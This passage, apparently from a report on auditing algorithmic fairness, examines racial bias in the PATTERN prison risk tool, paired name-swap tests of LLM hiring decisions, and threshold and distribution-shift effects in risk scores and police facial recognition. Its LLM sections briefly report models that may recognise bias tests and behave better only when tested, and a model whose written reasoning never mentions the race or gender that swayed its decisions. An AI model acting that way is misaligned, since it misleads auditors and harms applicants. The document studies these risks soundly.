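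The figures below are for men released in 2019 and use the general scale, which covers any rearrest or return to custody. A flag here means medium or high risk. The National Institute of Justice published the error rates and the counts needed to calculate the outcome rates at each risk level.

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
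| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| Outcome rate at minimum risk | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 3% |
| Outcome rate at low risk | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% | 20% |
| Outcome rate at medium risk | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% | 53% |
| Outcome rate at high risk | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% | 80% |
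| AUC | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The false positive rate for Black men is more than twice the rate for white men, much as it was with COMPAS. Base rates explain only part of this gap. If Black men had the same predictive value and false negative rate as white men, Chouldechova's formula would give them a false positive rate of about 25 percent, but the actual rate is 41 percent. The other 16 points aren't all bias, since a single threshold can also produce different predictive values and false negative rates in groups with different risks. But the Justice Department can't reply, as Northpointe did, that a rating means the same thing for everyone, because Black men had a lower outcome rate than white men at every risk level.

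The largest discrepancy involves Native American men. By this definition, 56 percent of those rated low risk reoffended, slightly more than the 55 percent of Black men rated medium risk. Yet of these two groups, only the low-risk one can earn the extra time credits.

Risk levels are broad, and people from different groups may cluster at different ends of the same level. The reviewers therefore also used a regression to estimate how much the chance of reoffending differs between groups at the same exact score. They estimated that, relative to white men, the score overpredicted reoffending by 6.6 percentage points for Black men, 4.3 points for Hispanic men and 9.3 points for Asian men, and underpredicted it by 12.5 points for Native American men.

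On the scale for violent rearrest, the two kinds of measure give opposite results. The false positive rate is 47 percent for Black men and 29 percent for white men, which suggests that the scale is too harsh on Black men. But at the same score, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men to have a violent rearrest, so by the calibration test the scale underestimates their risk. The predictive value of a flag is also higher for Black men, at 36 percent against 27 percent. If the predictive value for Black men fell to 27 percent while the tool caught the same share of those with a violent rearrest, their false positive rate would rise to 72 percent, greatly widening the gap in false positive rates.

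The results for women show that groups can have similar false positive rates even when a score is calibrated differently for them. On the general scale, the false positive rate was 13 percent for Black women and 11 percent for white women. But at the same score, Black women were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women. Their base rate of reoffending was also lower, at 27 percent compared with 34 percent.

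The National Institute of Justice mentions that definitions of fairness conflict and that five groups are harder to treat consistently than two. Both points are valid, but they are a weak defence of these results. The impossibility theorems explain why a calibrated PATTERN would still have unequal error rates, but not why PATTERN isn't calibrated. Calibration is possible whatever the base rates are, and it is the property that Congress told the department to check.

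The review also gives no error rates by race for the combined rating, only for each scale separately. The combined rating matters most to prisoners because they can earn the extra credits only if they are rated minimum or low on both scales. About 4.5 percent of men pass the general scale but fail the violence scale, so they don't earn the credits.

### Which gaps could be chance

PATTERN's reviewers report a significance test for each difference in the regression. Hispanic men were 1.3 points more likely to have a violent rearrest than white men with the same violence score, and this small difference is statistically significant because each group included thousands of men. Asian women were 9.9 points less likely to reoffend than white women with the same general score. That gap is over seven times as large, but it narrowly misses significance because the sample included only 96 Asian women.

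The z-test for selection rates also works for error rates if the auditor uses the right denominators. Among women with no new offence on record, the general scale flagged 119 of 908 Black women and 155 of 1,389 white women. The z for these false positive rates is about 1.4, so chance could easily explain the difference. Among the women flagged, 140 of 259 Black women and 260 of 415 white women did have a new offence on record. The z for these predictive values is about 2.2, which is significant, and an auditor who tested only false positive rates would miss this disparity.

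Small groups can produce absurd error rates. On the women's violence scale, the false negative rate for Asian women is 100 percent because only one Asian woman was rearrested for a violent offense, and the tool had not flagged her. The reviewers rightly mark results where any cell has fewer than 30 people, but a reader who copies the percentage without the mark will be misled.

In the second review, the National Institute of Justice reported that 28 of 48 comparisons between racial groups were significant, too many to be explained by chance, which would produce two or three. The reviewers added that a significant difference does not necessarily invalidate a tool, particularly in a large sample. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) published tests of PATTERN's accuracy and racial neutrality in a criminology journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*. Labrecque and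 Hester are the government's contracted reviewers, so the article is not an independent check on their work.

### Errors in the tool itself

The most immediate benefit of the annual reviews was finding mistakes that had little to do with race. When the first reviewers examined the data and computer code behind PATTERN, they found so many that they postponed the statistical validation. The published scoring guide gave wrong points for three items and a wrong cut-off for men. On the women's violence scale, for example, a long criminal history could add as many as 20 points when it should have added no more than 10. According to the National Institute of Justice, these errors put 1,745 people in the wrong risk category, and the Bureau of Prisons committed to reassessing them.

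The data used to set the weights had deeper problems. The developers had counted enrolment in a course as completion, and each day of work in the federal prison industries as a separate completed work programme. When the reviewers corrected these and other errors, 37 of 60 weights changed. They compared the old version with a provisional new one for everyone in custody on 28 November 2020. The new version moved 5,130 men and 348 women across the line between low and medium risk, some in each direction. The department wanted further analysis before approving any new weights, so for the time being it corrected only the published scoring errors.

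The second review found that staff were filling in the tool's forms by hand and making mistakes. For more than 20 percent of prisoners, the risk level they recorded differed from the one a computer calculated from the same records. Mistakes were most common on complicated items such as misconduct and courses. The bureau automated the scoring in August 2021, which also saved staff time.

None of these repairs closed the racial gaps. The reviewers found similar differences when they ran the same tests on the original data, so the coding errors had not caused the gaps. After public comment on the first version, the department had already dropped two items, age at first arrest and whether the person had surrendered voluntarily, because critics believed they made racial disparities worse.

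The Attorney General raised the cut-off between low and medium risk on the general scales when adopting the corrected version in April 2022. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that this made more people eligible for extra credits but left the ratio between white and Hispanic women unchanged. The department acknowledged that the change would not correct the overprediction. Moving a cut-off changes some people's risk category, but not their scores or their chances of rearrest.

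The overprediction has grown. For Black men on the general scale, the reviewers found no significant difference among people released in 2014 and 2015, but the gap was 2 points for 2016 releases, 3 points for 2017 and 6.6 points for 2019. The reviewers applied the same scoring guide to every year, so the cause must lie in the people released or in what happened to them afterwards. They suggest that changes in arrest rates may have contributed. Those changes cannot fully explain the overprediction for Black women, whose risk the tool already overpredicted in the data used to build it.

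The main remedy under study is to predict reconviction instead of rearrest. In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the necessary records. More than two years later, GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether the data would be usable.

### A late annual review

The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists four reviews of PATTERN, dated January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, which are 11, 15 and 17 months apart. In January 2026, GAO stated that the department had validated the tool annually, as the law requires, but still named the August 2024 review as the most recent. The dates don't support GAO's statement, because the last two intervals were longer than a year and another 17 months had passed without a fifth review by the time GAO reported. The first review also had no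 statistical validation.

The delay matters more than usual because the fifth review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include prisoners whose PATTERN scores could have affected their release dates.

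## Stress tests that change the person and nothing else

In a paired test, the tester submits two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as the applicant's name, and compares the results. The test doesn't require data on what happens to people later, so the tester can run it before anyone uses the system. Reviewers of a risk score, by contrast, have to wait years to find out whom the police arrested again.

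### How a paired test works

The tester starts with real cases, such as CVs that an employer received, because invented ones may lack details that affect the decision. The tester then makes two copies of each CV that differ in one signal, such as the name, the dialect of the cover letter, or a plain statement of the person's race or age. The system judges each copy separately, under the same instructions and settings. The tester counts the reversals, which are pairs where one copy passes and the other fails, and calculates whether chance could explain them.

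Suppose a tester puts 1,000 CVs through a screening tool twice, once with a distinctively white name and once with a distinctively Black one. In 960 pairs, both copies get the same result. In 30 pairs only the white-named copy passes, and in 10 only the Black-named copy does. McNemar's test, the standard one for paired results, ignores the 960 pairs that agree. If the tool had no preference, each reversal would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test measures how far the split is from even:

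χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of reversals in each direction. If b is 30 and c is 10, the result is 19² ÷ 40, or about 9.0. A result above 3.84 is conventionally considered statistically significant. If reversals were equally likely in either direction, a split this uneven would occur less than three times in 1,000.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the applicants were instead 2,000 different people, and the tool passed 50 percent of the 1,000 white applicants and 48 percent of the 1,000 Black applicants. The z-test for selection rates would give a z-score of only 0.9, too low to distinguish the gap from chance.

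The net gap in the example is 20 in 1,000, or two percentage points. If an employer had 100,000 Black applicants a year, about 3,000 would fail because of their names and 1,000 would pass because of them, a net loss of 2,000. The same gap gives an impact ratio of 0.96 if the tool passes 50 percent of the white-named copies, but only 0.6 if it passes 5 percent.

Human recruiters have shown a gap of about the same size. In the economists' experiment with 83,000 invented applications, distinctively Black names lowered employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, as Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues note in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026).

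Some reversals have nothing to do with race. Language models can give different answers to identical requests, and almost any edit can change the result in a borderline case. If the tool had produced 220 reversals one way and 200 the other, the net gap would still be two points, but χ² would be only 0.9. A careful tester also submits some CVs twice without changes, and replaces some names with others associated with the same race. If replacing Todd with Brent causes as many reversals as replacing Todd with Jamal, the tool is probably inconsistent rather than biased.

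### Two early experiments on language models

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The researchers had a language model write short descriptions of people awaiting a yes-or-no decision, and kept 70 kinds of decision in which "yes" was the better outcome for the person. These included job offers, rental applications, public housing, mortgages and parole. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races in each description, which made 9,450 prompts.

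Tamkin and colleagues measured how much each trait changed the log-odds of "yes", rather than counting reversals. On this scale, an increase of 1 raises a 50 percent chance to 73 percent. The model favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over a white man of 60, and it was less favourable to people older than 60. When the prompts gave names instead of stating race and gender, the effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer significant. Adding a statement that discrimination was illegal, or an instruction to ignore demographic details, removed most of the differences. They warned that a good result on their test would not justify using a model for such decisions.

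In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) changed the dialect a person wrote in and never mentioned race. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, then asked 12 models, the newest of them GPT-4, to judge the writers. In an imaginary trial for an unspecified crime, with the tweet as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 percent of the writers of African American English and 62.1 percent of the writers of standard American English. When the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7 percent of the first group and 22.8 percent of the second. They also matched African American English with less prestigious jobs.

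These percentages don't estimate what would happen in real trials, because no court would convict someone based on a tweet. They also combine the translated pairs with a second set of tweets that differed in content as well as dialect, although the researchers report that both sets gave consistent results. The more lasting finding is that the models responded differently to dialect than to a stated race, so a test that only stated the person's race would have missed the bias. GPT-4 produced only flattering adjectives, such as "brilliant", when asked directly about African Americans, but it associated the dialect with "suspicious" and "aggressive". Training on human ratings of answers had improved the models' explicit descriptions of African Americans, but had no clear effect on their response to dialect.

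### Realistic prompts bring back the gaps

Most of the newer experiments concern hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple prompts like those of Tamkin and colleagues and confirmed that instructions against bias nearly eliminated the gaps. They then kept the instructions and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and text about its culture from its careers page.

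When the prompt included details from Meta, three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for white candidates with the same CVs. For Mistral Small, which anyone can download, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The gap stayed about the same after the researchers deleted the phrases praising diversity from Meta's text, so those phrases don't seem to explain the preference.

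The models' explanations did not help detect this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. None of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender. A manager who reads the explanations for individual decisions would find a plausible reason each time, and could see the pattern only by comparing the decisions on paired CVs.

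These prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, so the gaps may differ in size in a working system. It makes sense to test the exact prompt that the employer uses, and to test it again after each edit, because the researchers couldn't predict which combination of details would produce a gap.

### The favoured group varies

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the classic version of the test on 14 models. They made four pairs of invented candidates for each of about 6,000 real job postings, 24,024 pairs in all, and asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, only the white-named candidate passed in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate passed in 443, a net gap of 2.1 percentage points in favor of white-named candidates (χ² ≈ 186). The result held when they allowed for the four pairs that shared each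 posting.

Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that developers' efforts to remove one bias may have created the opposite one. That explanation is plausible, but the claim of a reversal between generations rests on a single model from 2023. Claude 2.0, released the same year, already favoured Black people when the prompt stated their race. The developer's training methods may matter more than a model's release date.

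A small net gap can also hide many changed decisions. The largest race gap was 3.0 points, for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but changing the name reversed that model's decision in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. About 2,180 of these reversals favoured the Black-named candidate and about 1,460 the white-named one. An applicant could reasonably object to such a tool whichever group it favours overall.

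Other kinds of software may favour the groups that these chat models disfavour. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, tested models that turn CVs and job descriptions into lists of numbers and rank the CVs by how closely they match the job description. Black men fared especially badly. White male names beat Black male names in all 27 comparisons, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Cutting the CVs down to a name and a job title made biased results 22 percent more common. An employer could use a ranking model to make a shortlist and a chat model to choose from it, so testing one step would reveal little about the other.

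Results also depend on the task. Keita and colleagues asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions that covered two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. Part of the gap came from wording, such as "technical lead" in the male versions where the female ones had "people manager". The researchers then gave both versions of 300 CVs the same wording. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models when they were told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of the four when they were told to act as a senior expert. A model that invites more women to interview may therefore still suggest lower pay for them, so an employer that uses it for both tasks needs to test both.

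### Instructions to ignore race or gender

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to disregard the trait. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tests this remedy with 65 scenarios adapted from Tamkin and colleagues. Each scenario had eight versions, one for every combination of two genders and four races. The researchers added a blind version, with race and gender removed, to see how the model decided without that information.

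For GPT-4.1, stating race and gender moved the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 3.85 from the blind answer. That is enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 98 percent, though it might not change an answer that was already near certain. Telling the model to ignore the information reduced the differences between groups but increased the average distance from the blind answer to 4.64. Asking it to imagine not knowing raised the distance to 9.24. A test that compares only Black and white versions would show an improvement, because it cannot detect a shift that affects both. Adding a blind version takes little work and shows whether the instruction has distorted the decisions in some other way.

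In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) converted 60 CVs to the standard Japanese format and created versions of each with twelve male and twelve female names. Across five models, the female versions scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to disregard gender made no meaningful difference, but a filter that replaced the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap. However, GPT-4o refused to answer 42 percent of the filtered prompts.

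Other details in a CV can reveal a candidate's race even after the name is removed. Karvonen and Marks took anonymous CVs and added membership of an alumni group, either at a historically Black university such as Howard or at a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the Black universities. To counter this, the researchers compared the numbers computed inside the model for Black and white people, and for men and women, found the direction in which each pair differs, and moved every candidate to the midpoint. This kept all the gaps below 2.5 points and had little effect on most of the models' general knowledge. An employer that rents a commercial model can't make this change, because only the developer has access to those numbers.

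### What developers publish

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a document called a system card. One that Anthropic published in June 2026 lists three evaluations of bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a short story doesn't contain the answer to a question. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the same month, reports that results in this area were similar to those of earlier models. The emphasis on politics is deliberate, as *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) calls even-handedness "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias".

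None of these three evaluations compares decisions on the same application under different names, a test the company's own researchers ran in 2023. A landlord or employer therefore can't infer from a good score that the model would treat two otherwise identical applicants alike.

A model may also recognise a published test. A bare prompt with a stereotypically Black or white name looks like a bias test, and Gao and colleagues took the names they tested from lists in famous experiments, which are probably in the models' training data. A model could learn to avoid discriminating in such cases and still do so in ordinary use. The results of Karvonen and Marks fit this explanation but don't prove it, since the company details might affect decisions in some other way. Testers can make recognition harder by using less familiar names and mixing the pairs into a stream of ordinary applications.

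### What a changed name stands for

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can change a person's race and nothing else, because they think race consists partly of a history, including where a family was able to live, which schools its children attended and how strangers treat them. Suppose a Black applicant's CV lists a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and the presidency of a Black student association. If the tester changes only the name, the second CV describes a white man with a very unusual background. If the tester also changes the college and the association, the two candidates no longer have the same qualifications. Neither version shows how the tool would have treated "the same person" if he had been white, and that phrase may have no clear meaning.

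The usual reply is that the test doesn't need such a person to exist, because a screening tool has only words to go on and a tester can change them. The test measures how the tool responds to the changed words. This answers the objection but limits what the test can prove. A tool that accepts Todd and rejects Jamal has responded to a name, and Keita and colleagues point out that names also convey education, income and citizenship. The tool may be responding to what the name suggests about class. It would still turn away more Black applicants, but a tester who attributed this to race would be wrong about the cause.

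Testers can partly separate race from class by choosing names with similar class associations, or by varying a signal other than the name. Karvonen and Marks used universities roughly matched for standing and region. Their edit to the models' internals, built from separate examples that varied race and gender, also shrank the gap between universities. This suggests that the models were responding to race and not only to a college's prestige.

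Testers should also check that the system detects the characteristic they changed. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in a sample of their CVs, the models correctly identified the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions at least 98.5 percent of the time, but the Native American versions only 48 percent of the time and the white versions 8 percent. When the models didn't identify the group, their answer was mostly "can't tell". A comparison of "Black" and "white" CVs may therefore compare Black candidates with candidates of no stated race.

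A paired test also misses any harm that doesn't depend on the signal it changes. The prison risk score PATTERN has no item for race, so two prisoners with identical records get identical scores. A paired test on race would find no reversals, even though PATTERN overpredicts reoffending by Black men.

### Reviewers who follow biased advice

Employers often answer concerns about biased software by saying that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard with 528 people, who had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers checked that the main candidates were about equally qualified, and used names and club memberships to signal race. Each participant did four rounds: one without advice, one with neutral advice, and two with advice from a simulated AI system that favoured either white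 candidates or candidates of another race.

Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. With biased advice, they favoured whichever group the system favoured. HR Dive reported that when the system recommended candidates of only one race, people resisted slightly but still followed it about 90 percent of the time. Some participants followed the advice even though they thought it was poor. Taking an implicit association test first, a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious stereotypes, made participants up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype of the job.

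The design probably exaggerates how readily recruiters follow the software's advice. Because the candidates were equally good, following it didn't mean choosing a worse one, and it was a reasonable way to break a tie under time pressure. A recruiter who sees that the software has passed over a much better candidate might overrule it. But candidates are often closely matched, and a human reviewer seems to offer little protection in those cases.

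*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of recruiters, using data from a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from automatic matching, and more deliberation led to fairer results. The two findings are compatible, because these recruiters had no recommendation to follow. An employer can check its own recruiters by sending the pairs through the whole process, including the human review, and counting reversals in the final shortlist. If the software alone produces 30 reversals against 10 and the shortlist shows the same split, the reviewers aren't correcting the imbalance.

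## Stress tests that change the conditions, and when to test again

A paired test changes the applicant and keeps the conditions around the tool the same, but those conditions can change too. A factory may close and hundreds of experienced workers apply at once, the police may start making more arrests in one district, or a vendor may sell its score to a country that keeps different records. Each of these is a distribution shift, a difference between the people or conditions that developers built a system on and those present when it is used. A tool that treated groups alike in last year's test may treat them differently after a shift.

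Testers can imitate some shifts with old records, by counting certain people more heavily than others. For the rest they need new data.

### A different mix of people

The simplest shift changes each group's share of the pool but not the people within each group. To simulate it, the tester weights each record by its group's new share divided by the old share. If one of two groups falls from 50 to 25 percent of applicants, each of its members gets a weight of 0.5, and each member of the other group gets a weight of 1.5.

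Changing only each group's share of the pool can't alter any rate calculated within one group. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) gives the example of a model that accepts 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another. If the groups are the same size, it accepts 60 percent of everyone. If the second group grows to three quarters of the pool, it accepts 50 percent of everyone, but the gap between the groups is still 40 points.

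Taturyan and colleagues use this arithmetic to define a model as fair if its overall acceptance rate stays the same whatever the mix of groups. In the example, the rate could range from 40 to 80 percent, a spread equal to the gap between the groups' rates. To build a fairer model, they train several versions on the same records, each reweighted to a different mix. They then look for the blend of versions that makes the fewest errors while keeping the acceptance rate near a target across the range of mixes. The developer doesn't need to know in advance which mix the model will be used on.

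The guarantee holds only if nothing changes within each group. The researchers prove that, in that case, any model that accepts both groups at equal rates will still do so under every mix. The method therefore protects against a mild kind of shift, but it would not cover a recession in which one group loses more jobs than another.

### A different base rate

Suppose a risk score flags 70 percent of the people who reoffend and 20 percent of those who don't. In a group of 1,000 where 40 percent reoffend, it flags 280 of the 400 reoffenders and 120 of the other 600. Its predictive value, the share of flagged people who reoffend, is 280 out of 400, or 70 percent. If only 20 percent reoffend, it flags 140 of the 200 reoffenders and 160 of the other 800, and its predictive value falls to 140 out of 300, or 47 percent.

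Now suppose two groups both start with a reoffending rate of 40 percent and only one falls to 20. In each group, the score still flags 70 percent of the people who reoffend and 20 percent of those who don't, so an auditor who compares error rates will find no change. But more than half of the flags in the group with less reoffending are now wrong. That group seems better off to an auditor who compares how often the score flags people, because the score flags 30 percent of its members and 40 percent of the other group's.

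Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that this pattern is general. The share of a group that a tool flags is:

share flagged = false positive rate + base rate × (share of reoffenders caught − false positive rate)

For this score, the flag rate is 20 percent plus half the base rate. If the base rates change, the two groups' flag rates stay equal only if both base rates change by the same amount, which would be a coincidence.

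A tester can simulate the fall from 40 to 20 percent by giving each reoffender's record a weight of 0.5 (20 ÷ 40) and every other record a weight of 1.33 (80 ÷ 60). The tester can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the base rate from the flag rate. If the score used to flag 40 percent of a group and now flags 30, the base rate has probably fallen to 20 percent. The tester can make this estimate years before the rearrest records arrive. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to choose a new threshold for each group and make the flag rates equal again.

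All of this assumes that reoffenders' records still resemble those of earlier reoffenders, that the same holds for people who don't reoffend, and that only the size of each group has changed. A change in policing can easily make that false. Suppose officers start arresting people for minor offences, and 100 of the 600 people who would have had no new arrest now get one. If the score had flagged 20 of those 100, it now flags 300 of 500 rearrested people, or 60 percent, down from 70 percent. A tester can simulate this by relabelling a random sample of people from one district as rearrested and recalculating every measure.

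### A score from Sweden in the Netherlands

Reweighting cannot reproduce the effect of moving a tool to another country, because too many things change at once. In 2018 the three organisations that run probation in the Netherlands began using OXREC, which uses thirteen characteristics to estimate a person's chance of reoffending within two years. Its weights come from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). Probation officers applied it about 43,500 times a year, to suspects and people with community sentences as well as prisoners.

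The developers tested the score on Dutch records before the launch. Its ranking accuracy (AUC) fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. The score also overestimated risk, because the Dutch group reoffended less, even though it included more drug users and violent offenders. The developers lowered everyone's score uniformly and kept the Swedish weights, which can correct the average but not errors in the weight of a single item. If unemployment predicts reoffending less strongly in the Netherlands than in Sweden, the score will still overestimate risk for unemployed people, and so for any group in which unemployment is common.

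The definitions of eleven of the thirteen items had also changed. In the Swedish data, for example, only paid work counted as employment, but the Dutch version also counts voluntary work and caring for one's children.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid estimated from simulated answers, not a count of real cases, that OXREC gave the wrong risk category for general reoffending about 21 percent of the time, usually one that was too low. These errors arose because the Dutch software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners and used a wrong weight for drug problems, and because the probation service had left out two items, migration background and severe mental illness. The Swedish data did not cause them.

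Nobody validated OXREC again after the launch, and the software errors went unnoticed for about seven years. The probation service never measured whether the score discriminated, although a Dutch professor, Gijs van Dijck, had warned in 2020 that the item on a person's neighbourhood could stand in for ethnicity. So the score clearly became less accurate when it was brought to the Netherlands, but its effect on gaps between groups is unknown. The service stopped using OXREC on 12 February 2026, according to the government's reply to the inspectorate, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). It plans to resume once it has made the improvements.

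### A different threshold

An operator can also change the gaps between groups by adjusting a single setting. British police compare photographs of unknown suspects with custody photos in the Police National Database. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and lists a custody photo as a candidate only if the score reaches an adjustable threshold.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of facial recognition software for the Home Office, the UK interior ministry. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photos with equal numbers from each ethnic group and sex. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't, where any candidate scoring above the threshold is a false match.

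| Threshold | Correct match found | False match: white | False match: Asian | False match: Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.90, a tester would conclude that the software makes no false matches for anyone. At 0.70, half of the searches for Black people who weren't in the database produced one. Whether the racial disparity shrinks or grows as the threshold falls depends on the measure. Between 0.80 and 0.70, the Black rate drops from more than 100 times the white rate to about four times, but the gap between the rates widens from 5 to 39 percentage points. The larger ratio is unreliable because the white rate at 0.80 seems to rest on a single false match.

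At the strictest threshold, 0.90, the software found the correct match for 98 percent of Asian people, 91 percent of white people and 87 percent of Black people.

The laboratory then reweighted its searches to match the people police arrest. Black women made up about 1 percent of arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they were 9 percent of the top candidates in searches that should have found nobody. White men made up 69 percent of arrests and 29 percent of these candidates. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does. This holds for the totals, since Black women were 37 percent of the false candidates when every group had an equal number of searches. But the software is still far more likely to produce a false match when police search for a Black woman, and that match may be another Black woman whose photograph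 is in the database.

The real database holds more than 19 million custody photos, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. That is about 100 times as many as in the test, so each search has many more chances of a false match at the same threshold. Liberty Investigates also reported that the bias had been known for over a year, and that police forces had argued successfully against a measure to address it because it gave them fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing not to have been told earlier. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, and says in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that this one can run at settings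 with no significant difference between groups.

That assurance holds only while the police keep to those settings. The same problem arose in 2023, after the laboratory tested the live face recognition used by London's Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that one of the laboratory's scientists told members of parliament the system was biased against Black people at low thresholds, and that he believed the police did not use those thresholds. A tester needs the actual setting from the system's logs, and should also test the settings that an operator under pressure for more leads might choose.

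### Searching for the worst-treated subgroup

At 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5 percent for Black people overall, but 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men. A subgroup search looks for such differences by calculating the error rate for every combination of recorded traits and ranking the results. If there are too many combinations, the tester can split the records by the trait that most affects the error rate, keep the group with the higher rate and split it again.

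Testing many groups makes chance differences a serious problem. Two sexes, five races, four age bands and ten regions make 400 combinations, and at the usual one-in-twenty standard about 20 of them would look significantly different even if the tool treated everyone alike. The worst of the 400 groups probably ranks worst partly by chance, so its error rate exaggerates the problem. One remedy is to find the worst group in half of the records and then test only that group on the other half, though each half contains fewer people.

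The National Physical Laboratory compared false match rates six times and judged that it did not need to correct for multiple comparisons. A simple, strict correction would divide the 0.05 significance threshold by six, to about 0.008. The differences by ethnicity, by age, and between Black women and Black men would remain statistically significant, but the overall difference between women and men, with a p-value of 0.025, would not.

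The laboratory did not analyze race, sex and age together. Younger people had more false matches than people over 41, so young Black women may well have had the highest rate. But the test included only 60 Black women, and splitting them into four age bands would have left about 15 in each. Testers who expect to look at subgroups have to recruit enough people for each one in advance.

### One valuation model in three housing markets

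The gaps between groups can also change while a tool's output stays the same. This is called fairness drift, a term from research on clinical prediction models. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) measured it in property tax.

In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, an assessor estimates each home's value, and the owner's tax is proportional to that estimate. For years the county valued cheaper homes at a larger share of their sale price than expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid a higher effective tax rate. Liu measures this with a slope that shows how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes as the price rises, with both on a logarithmic scale. A slope of zero is fair, and Chicago's was about −0.43 in 2020. At that slope, if the county valued a $200,000 home at its full price, it would value a $543,000 home at only 65 percent of its price.

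The assessor's old method used a separate linear regression for each township, followed by undocumented manual adjustments. The new one is a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees and uses finer data, such as flood risk and distance to public transport. The county reassesses a third of its territory each year and keeps the values in force for three years, so the model reached Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. Liu compared the change in slope in each area with the change over the same months in areas that were not being reassessed or, for the southern suburbs, in areas that already had the new model.

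| | Slope before | Effect of the reassessment | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, 2021 | −0.43 | +0.22 | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| North, 2022 | −0.22 | +0.04, not significant | 17.1% | 15.9% |
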